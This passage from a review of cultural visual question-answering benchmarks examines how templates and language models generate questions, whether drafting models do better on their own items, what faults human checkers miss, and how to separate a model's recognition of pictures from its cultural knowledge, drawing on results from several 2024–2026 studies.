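The instructions for judging correctness also work against requiring both the picture and cultural knowledge. Annotators had to mark an answer as incorrect if it required knowledge they could not infer directly from the picture. Under that rule, they would have to reject "Christmas season" as an answer to the question about puto bumbong, because the photograph does not show when Filipinos sell it.

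Templates can produce questions without a language model. *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) compiled a list of 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and wrote questions with gaps for details such as a country. Native speakers translated these into 30 languages and dialects, and a program filled in the gaps. A text model chose distractors by comparing the dishes' names and descriptions and picking similar ones. This produced more than a million items, though many are versions of one another. In the larger test set, each group of 15,000 questions uses only about 500 pictures.

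Templates make it easy to change one detail of a question at a time and to produce thousands of variations, which would take far too long to write by hand. GPT-4o chose the right name for 88% of the dishes when the question gave no context, 92% when it gave helpful context such as the country, and 82% when the context could mislead. In one misleading example, the speaker mentions lunch at a Korean restaurant before asking about a picture of eggs Benedict. However, the templates cover only a dish's name and origin, not when people eat it or what it means to them.

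In *BLEnD-Vis*, models also made the pictures. The researchers began with 500 questions about everyday life in 16 regions that people had already answered. GPT-4o kept the questions whose answers a picture could show and reversed them, so a question about which food people in a region eat became one about which region a food belongs to. In the version with a picture, the food is called "this food". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image then generated 4,916 pictures. People checked all 313 rewritten templates and corrected 39 (12%), but examined only 500 of the pictures.

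Newly generated pictures cannot have appeared with captions in a model's training data. But in this design, the prompt for each picture included the region, which is also the answer to the question, so the image model could have added clothes, buildings or scenery typical of that region. GPT-4o identified the right region for 92% of the items with pictures but only 63% of those that named the object instead. Since a name normally identifies an object at least as clearly as a picture does, the pictures probably contained extra clues.

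The researchers also suggest that generated pictures can add cultural cues. They found that models' scores on these pictures were within 2% of their scores on real photographs, which may contain such cues too. Generating a second set without naming the region in the prompt would show how much naming it contributes to the cues.

Some teams use similar methods to make training data. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes CulturalGround, which has about 30 million questions in 39 languages. Templates turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions, and language models rewrote them in more natural local phrasing. The prompt required questions that did not reveal the answer and went beyond simple identification. A few wrong answers matter less in a training set of this size than in a test, where a model that responds correctly loses a point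 for each one.

### Does a model do better on its own questions?

A model might score higher on questions it drafted, because those questions could favour facts it can already recall and wording it can already handle. This worry comes mainly from work on text-only benchmarks. For cultural questions with pictures, the closest evidence is how well the drafting models scored on their own questions.

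In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) built the newest example, CulturalBind, from Wikipedia articles about 1,090 cultural concepts. GPT-5.2 wrote questions from the articles, and each concept's name was then replaced with a pointer.

| Benchmark | Drafting model | Its own score | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA, first version | GPT-4 | Above 90% for some countries | LLaVA-NeXT not far behind |
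| K-Viscuit | GPT-4-Turbo | 80.8% | GPT-4o 89.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 81.6%, Claude 3 Opus 70.0% |
| SEA-VQA | GPT-4 | 36.5% | Gemini Pro Vision 27.5% |
| CulturalBind | GPT-5.2 | 40.2% | Gemma 3 27B 33.7% |

A model can fail its own questions because it has more information when it writes them. GPT-4-Turbo had the object's name and background notes when it drafted K-Viscuit's questions, but only the picture and the options when it answered them. Source texts also let a model write questions about facts it cannot recall. GPT-5.2 scored only 68% on CulturalBind's questions even when they named the concept, which made the picture unnecessary. Many of the facts evidently came from Wikipedia rather than from the model's memory.

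SEA-VQA's low scores may partly reflect bad questions. Urailertprasert and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "three nearly correct alternatives", and some of these may be fully correct. For example, one question is why people bring sand to temples during a Thai festival. Thais could defend at least two of the options, making artworks as offerings and donating the sand for temple restoration or public works. They report no human scores, so we can't tell how common this problem is. Their overall score for GPT-4 is also uncertain, since weighting their country scores by the number of questions gives 43%.

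GPT-4o scored highest on K-Viscuit, 8 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and is closely related to the model that drafted the questions. Its lead is weak evidence that models do better on questions drafted by a related model, because GPT-4o also led an earlier Gemini model by 8 points on the final CulturalVQA, where people wrote the questions.

To measure the advantage, researchers could have two models draft questions from the same pictures and notes, and then have both models answer all of them. Suppose the results were as follows:

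| | Model A's score | Model B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions drafted by A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Questions drafted by B | 74% | 72% | 2 points |

A scores higher on both sets, but its lead is 8 points larger on the questions it wrote. If the two models benefit equally from having written the questions, each gains about 4 points on its own set. With only one set, nobody could separate this gain from A's greater ability. None of the benchmarks in the earlier table compared models on both their own and each other's questions, so it remains unproven that models do better on cultural picture questions they wrote themselves.

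### Faults that checkers miss

Some faults survive checking. Park and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo not to use the object's name in questions about cultural knowledge, yet one of their published sample questions is about the significance of "the gat (traditional hat)" worn by a doll. The rule covered only the name supplied with the picture, and that may have been the doll's name, not the hat's. Another sample question is about the traditional Korean way to hold a glass while receiving a drink. Anyone who knows Korean manners can choose "Two hands" without seeing the picture.

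The distractors have faults too. A question about the name of a historical Korean map offers two romanised Korean names alongside "Medieval European Map" and "Ancient Roman Map". Since the benchmark covers only Korea, a guesser can rule out the last two, which also break the prompt's rules on distractors.

Similar clues survived in CulturalVQA and CVQA, whose questions were written by people, so these examples do not show that models write worse questions than people do. Checkers are probably too willing to approve a fluent, plausible draft, even when it has a fault they might have noticed in a clumsy one, but none of these teams tested this. They could have mixed deliberately faulty drafts into the checkers' work and counted how many the checkers approved.

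Factual errors and questions without a clear answer are better documented. Urailertprasert and colleagues found that nearly 15% of GPT-4's drafts were unusable, often because the answer, such as the time of day or a person's mood, could not be determined from the picture. For M2CQA, GPT-4.1 wrote a supposedly true statement that Middle Eastern cuisine commonly uses star anise and that the spice is visible in a picture of chicken biryani. When Qwen3-VL-32B had to reason before answering, it recognised the star anise but rejected the statement because the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. Mousi and colleagues count this as the model's error, but a knowledgeable cook might also doubt the claim about Middle Eastern cuisine.

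Uniform phrasing can distort a whole benchmark. In *BLEnD-Vis*, asking which region something belongs to, instead of which thing belongs to a region, lowered the average score on the text questions by only 2 points. But the score for the United States rose from 65% to 77%, while the score for North Korea fell from 49% to 35%. The gap grew from 15 points to 42, possibly because models tend to name well-known countries when they are unsure. Human writers would probably have mixed the two kinds of question. Reversing a question changes more than its phrasing, so this result does not show that a language model's typical style has the same effect. The evidence for that concern still comes mostly from text-only work.

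Relying on source texts also limits which parts of a culture a benchmark can cover. SEA-VQA includes only traditions that UNESCO recognises, so all its Singaporean questions are about hawker culture, the country's tradition of communal food stalls. CulturalBind has 199 concepts from Eastern Asia but only 24 from Western Africa, a difference that Nikandrou and colleagues attribute to gaps in Wikidata and Wikipedia. A human writer from Ghana could fill some of those gaps from memory.

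### What the models of 2026 can and cannot do

CulturalBind shows that newer models can draft questions that are mostly clear and true to their sources. Nikandrou and colleagues checked a sample of 200 questions and answers. Of the encyclopedic questions, which ask for facts that a picture cannot show, 89% were clear and had a single right answer, and the article supported the answer for 95%. A typical unclear question asked "where" without specifying whether the answer should be a region or a country. A typical faulty answer was "coconut" where the article had "lentils and coconut". If the sample is representative, more than 500 of the 5,298 encyclopedic questions are unclear, so people still need to read the questions.

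Unlike the questions in CulturalVQA's first version, these were also difficult for the model that wrote them. GPT-5.2 scored 40% when it had to identify the concept from a picture. Nikandrou and colleagues had removed questions that it could answer without the picture, and this would have lowered its score.

But a difficult question doesn't necessarily test cultural knowledge. More than 60% of the encyclopedic questions concern history, geography or language, including dates and the origins of words. Many people who have eaten a dish all their lives don't know where its name comes from. Nikandrou and colleagues checked the answers against Wikipedia but did not report how well people from each culture answered the questions. Some of the questions may therefore be as unsuitable as one about the first printed recipe for puto bumbong.

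A stronger model could fix the ambiguous "where" questions and incomplete answers, and might predict fairly well what people in a country know. Designers would still have to check those predictions with insiders, and use outsiders to find the questions that need no cultural knowledge. Models are already useful for tasks that need less cultural judgment, such as suggesting distractors, rewording questions or looking for names a writer forgot to remove. Kołos and colleagues divided the work similarly for PoVisLE in 2026, with people writing all the questions and models helping to find the ones that leaked.

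## When a model fails, did it not see or not know?

Suppose a model gets the question about the purple rice cakes wrong. It may not have recognised them as puto bumbong, or it may not know that Filipinos sell puto bumbong around Christmas. The answer is marked wrong either way, and a benchmark's overall score also hides the difference. A model that recognises 60% of the things in the pictures and knows 80% of the facts would score about 48% if the two were independent, and so would a model with those figures reversed. The difference matters to developers because captioned pictures should help with recognition, while text about the culture should help with facts.

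### Three questions about each picture

To separate seeing from knowing, researchers can ask three questions where the benchmark asks one:

- **Naming**, with the picture: "What is the name of this rice cake?"
- **Fact by name**, without the picture: "When do people in the Philippines usually sell puto bumbong?"
- **Full item**, with the picture: "When is this food usually sold in the Philippines?"

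Each question needs a new conversation, because a model that has just named the cake has already solved part of the full item. All three questions also need the same format. If only the naming question has answer options, the model will seem better at recognition than it is.

The table shows invented results for 100 pictures.

| Names it? | Knows the fact by name? | Full item right? | Pictures | Likely explanation |
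|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 | It saw and knew |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 | It did not connect the two |
| Yes | No | No | 10 | It lacked the fact |
| No | Yes | No | 20 | It did not recognise the thing |
| No | No | No | 10 | It lacked both |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | A guess, or a clue in the picture |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6 | A guess, or recognition without the right name |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | A guess or a leak |

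Running only the full items would give a score of 52%. The other two questions show that recognition is the bigger problem, since the model could not name the thing in 30 of its 48 failures and lacked the fact in 20 (both were missing in 10). The model also gave 12 of its 52 right answers without the name or the fact. Some of those may still be legitimate, because a model can know a dish by sight but call it something the reference answers do not include.

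### Failing with both pieces in hand

In eight of these cases, the model could name the thing and knew the fact but still failed. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure on its own in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on pictures of everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits. For each model, they kept a question only if the model identified the thing in the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer when given random pixels and no name.

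On the remaining questions, the models averaged 84.70% when they were given the name and an uninformative picture, but 42.05% when they were given the real picture and no name. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, where the models scored 98.66% on sums in text and 31.28% when the digit was in a picture. Models that could read a handwritten 5 and add 5 and 17 often failed at "the digit in the image + 17".

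The filter makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. It kept questions that a model had answered correctly with the name in the prompt, even by luck, and removed those the model had guessed correctly without the name. Luck is unlikely to explain a halving, though, and it can hardly explain the sums. A bigger reservation is that these models date from about 2023.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, filtered less and found smaller gaps. They checked only that a model could name the subject of a picture, usually a celebrity, then asked for facts about the subject by name and by picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45.3% with the name to 27.6% with the picture, and the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B's fell from 65.6% to 53.4%. Qwen2-VL, which has a different design and training method, fell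 only from 47.6% to 43.3%, so better training can apparently remove much of the problem.

Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that recognition takes up too many of the model's fixed number of processing layers. When they replaced one picture's internal representation with another's, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept naming the swapped-in subject for swaps up to about layer 20, well past the middle of the network. That leaves few layers for recalling the fact. A common mistake fits this explanation. When asked for the spouse of the person in the picture, models often named the person in the picture.

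Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-ASIA*, found similar failures on cultural questions. Their benchmark covers eight Asian countries, and each picture question has a text version with the same options. They took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly in text but reasoned about wrongly from the picture, and replaced the picture with the model's own description of it. The model then got 19 of them right, so in those cases it had seen enough. In one case it had recognised a statue of Guan Yu, a Chinese general whom many people worship, but made false statements about him until the description replaced the picture. In the other 31 cases, the description may have left out something important. By contrast, a model asked about the deity Erlang Shen concentrated on the main figure and failed to see the best clue to who he was, his dog in the corner.

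Missing facts were still the more common problem. Zheng and colleagues took 232 multi-step questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had failed and split each into three to eight simpler ones. For 62.1% of the original questions, Claude got at least one of the simpler ones wrong. For the other 37.9%, it got them all right, so it had the necessary facts. It could then answer the original question in most of these cases (35.3% of the 232) but still failed in the rest (2.6%).

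### Describing a thing and recognising it

Nikandrou and colleagues come closest to asking all three questions about culture in CulturalBind. They tested models on naming each concept and on encyclopedic facts about it, and also asked them to describe the concept from its name and answer text questions about its appearance.

| Model | Describes it from the name | Facts, by name | Appearance, by name | Names it from the picture | Facts, by picture |
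|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 44.6% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 52.2% | 56.8% | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2% | 31.1% | 37.3% | 31.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 47.1% | 55.7% | 36.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2% | 32.4% | 39.5% | 34.6% | 23.9% |

A model may know from text that a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, has a wooden body and a flaring bell, and still not recognise one in a photograph. Making the model larger improves its knowledge from text much more than its recognition of photographs. Qwen3-VL 32B beat the 4B version by 21 points on descriptions but by less than 2 on naming.

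GPT-5.2 lost the most, 27.5 points, when the picture replaced the name. Part of this drop comes from removing questions that it could answer without a picture. Its 40.2% with the picture is still higher than the score of about 30% (0.446 × 0.677) that it would get if it needed both the right name and the fact, and the two were independent. Perhaps the concepts it recognises are also the ones it answers questions about best. Or it may often not need the exact name, since recognising a South Indian wind instrument could be enough to answer where people play it.

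Nikandrou and colleagues then took concepts that a model had failed to name and adjusted the model, or its prompt, so that it would name them. Most methods fixed more than 90% of the naming errors. But when the concept was shown in a picture, scores on the factual questions stayed between about 8% and 28%. In a sample of 422 such questions for Qwen3-VL 8B, 35 wrong answers became right, 21 right answers became wrong, and the rest did not change.

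Many more answers should have improved if the model had lacked only the name. It also lacked many of the facts, since it answered only 39% of the fact questions by name across the whole benchmark. The adjustment may also have taught it to produce a word for a picture without connecting the picture to what it knew about the word.

In their benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, De Leon and colleagues asked models whether a site is in Metro Manila, elsewhere in Luzon, in the Visayas or in Mindanao, once giving the site's name and once showing a picture instead. All seven models did worse with the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 91.2% to 83.6%, and GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost 24 points. Always answering "Luzon" would score 34.7%.

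De Leon and colleagues did not first check that the models recognised the sites, so the drop mixes failures to recognise with failures to connect. They read a sample of Gemini's reasoning and found that the model had usually mistaken the site for another, which is a failure of recognition. The benchmark also has a naming question for every site. Counting location errors only for sites that a model had named correctly would separate the two causes for the other models without any new questions.

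### Recognition and application in K-Viscuit

K-Viscuit labels its questions as recognition or application, which seems to separate seeing from knowing. Park and colleagues report scores for each type.

| Model | Recognition | Application |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.21% | 59.76% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 55.27% | 64.29% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.20% | 67.38% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.90% | 81.90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.97% | 80.24% |
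| GPT-4o | 92.41% | 87.86% |

The application score given here for Gemini is the one published for Claude 3 Opus. The two models' published application scores seem to be swapped, because their overall scores can be reproduced only by switching the application scores back.

Seven of the nine open models did better on application than on recognition. This is surprising, because applying knowledge about a thing should require recognising it first. Park and colleagues suspect that recognising things from different cultures is inherently hard for models. But the two types also differ in their questions and distractors. A model has to tell the men's quarters in a traditional house from the women's quarters to name them, but it may only have to see that the house is old and Korean to answer a question about how people heated such houses. Some application questions also reveal their answers, like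 the one about holding a glass with two hands. These models' higher application scores are therefore weak evidence that their cultural knowledge is better than their recognition.

GPT-4o's results are easier to interpret. It failed to recognise only about 8% of the pictures and got 12% of the application questions wrong. Even if it had answered the application questions wrongly for every picture it failed to recognise, roughly a third of its application errors would remain, and those would have to come from missing knowledge or faulty items.

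Park and colleagues also ran a more direct test with GPT-4o-mini. They placed the recognition question and its answer before each application question, so the model no longer had to identify the pictured item. Its application score rose from 74.31% to 81.30%, eliminating about a quarter of its errors. Heritage questions gained the most, from 69% to 92%, while drinks and religion did not change. The added question and answer may also have helped a little by showing the model what a good answer looked like. Adding a recognition question and answer about a different picture would have measured that effect.

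Their experiment with documents is harder to interpret, although the effects are larger. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 43.66% on the food questions without documents, 78.87% with hand-picked documents and 68.31% with documents that a search program retrieved. The program searched with a caption by GPT-4-Turbo, which had been asked to name the dish, so a stronger model had already done the recognising. GPT-4o, which needed less help, fell from 88.73% to 83.10% with the retrieved documents, probably because some were about the wrong dish.

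A cleaner version would supply recognition and knowledge separately. Giving the model only the name of the dish would remove the need to recognise it. Giving it documents on several similar dishes, without saying which one is in the picture, would supply the knowledge but still require the model to recognise the dish.

In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retrieval experiment on CVQA and WorldCuisines and saw the same pattern. Retrieved articles helped small models, but the benefit shrank as models grew, and some large models did worse with the articles. Their best-case condition for CVQA can't separate seeing from knowing either, because CVQA has no reference documents and they instead used a caption written by a model that had seen the right answer.

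### Comparing countries and languages

Models may score lower on one country than on another because they know less about it or because the questions are harder. The CVQA team acknowledges this problem in its own data, where some writers asked simpler questions than others. Zheng and colleagues removed one complication by taking each model's best score in any of a country's languages. Average scores were highest for Korean culture, at 64%, and Vietnamese culture, at 63%, while Mongolian culture trailed. But a different team wrote the questions for each country, so the Korean questions may have been easier. Having people from each country answer the questions about their country would give some idea of how much the difficulty varies.

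Countries can also differ in their mix of subjects, which is easier to correct. De Leon and colleagues did so in a comparison of sites within the Philippines. On the hard naming questions, models scored 61.9% on sites with a high official status and 74.1% on the others. Religious buildings, which models found hard to tell apart, made up 44% of the high-status sites but under 4% of the rest. When the researchers gave both groups the same mix of building types, the gap shrank from 12.3 points to 5.7. The same calculation would work for two countries whose writers favoured different subjects, though it cannot correct for one country having harder questions within a subject.

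A model may also see the thing and know the fact but misread the question because of its language. To test this, Kołos and colleagues translated 465 PoVisLE questions into English and German by machine and corrected the translations by hand.

| Model | Polish | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 75.16% | 68.12% | 68.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.94% | 66.94% | 66.03% |
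| GPT-5.4 | 68.35% | 70.40% | 63.53% |
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 40.44% | 39.02% | 36.94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 38.75% | 47.04% | 44.83% |

The small Qwen model gained 8 points in English, so on a fair number of questions it could see and knew enough but had trouble with the Polish. The large Qwen model lost 7 points in both translations, perhaps because it connects Polish words more readily with what it knows about Poland. But 120 of the 465 questions were about the Polish language itself, including spelling and dialect, and some of these must work less well in translation. Open-ended answers also had to be in Polish. With a sample of this size, differences of one or two points mean little.

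A poor translation can make a model seem to lack knowledge. When Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate K-Viscuit into Korean, GPT-4o's score dropped from 89.50% to 76.56%. With the English text as well, it scored only 79.76%. If weak Korean were the only problem, GPT-4o could have relied on the English, so mistakes in the translation probably lowered its score.

Other studies suggest that the local language helps when a model knows it well. Zheng and colleagues found that models often did better in English than in languages with little training data, but this advantage shrank or reversed for Chinese and Japanese. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) reports that accuracy on long videos was usually highest when the question was in the video's language.

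### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 75.4% on CVQA and 61.36% on CulturalVQA. A year later, Anugraha and colleagues measured 74.34% on CVQA for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Newer benchmarks are better for assessing the models of 2026. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents one of these, a second Polish benchmark with 300 questions about pictures and others about sound and documents.

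| Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tanawpamana, hard naming questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.9% |
| PUMA, picture questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% |
| PoVisLE | Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 71.45% |
| CulturalBind, facts by picture | GPT-5.2 | 40.2% |

These scores are not comparable, because the Tanawpamana questions have four options and test only recognition, while the CulturalBind questions are open-ended and require facts that many insiders may not know.

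On PUMA's picture questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.3%, 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were new, so the newer model is unlikely to have learned the answers from a published copy. Dadas and colleagues did not test the same facts with questions that named the subject instead of showing it, so the gap may come from better image recognition, more knowledge or better use of both.

On CVQA and CulturalVQA, a rise would be harder to trust, because a later model may have trained on the published answers.

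In the CulturalBind table, larger models outscored smaller ones mainly on the text questions, so their better scores on the picture questions probably come more from knowledge than from vision. The same may be true of recent gains, but the table compares models by size, and newer models may differ from older ones in other ways.

The other result comes from Kołos and colleagues, who ran Qwen3.5-397B on PoVisLE with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning raised its score from 58.25% to 71.45%. The model had the same training in both runs, so the gain didn't come from learning new facts about Poland. It must have come from better use of what the model could already extract from the pictures and recall from training, or from more consistent answers when the options were reordered. Some of the gain came from better guessing, because reasoning also raised the score without the pictures, from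 26.25% to 31.80%.

To explain why a newer model scores higher than an older one, researchers could give both models all three questions about new photographs. A higher naming score would suggest better seeing, and a higher score on the facts by name would suggest more knowledge. If only the score on the full items rose, the newer model would be either better at connecting the picture with the facts or better at guessing. A text-only test could help tell which.
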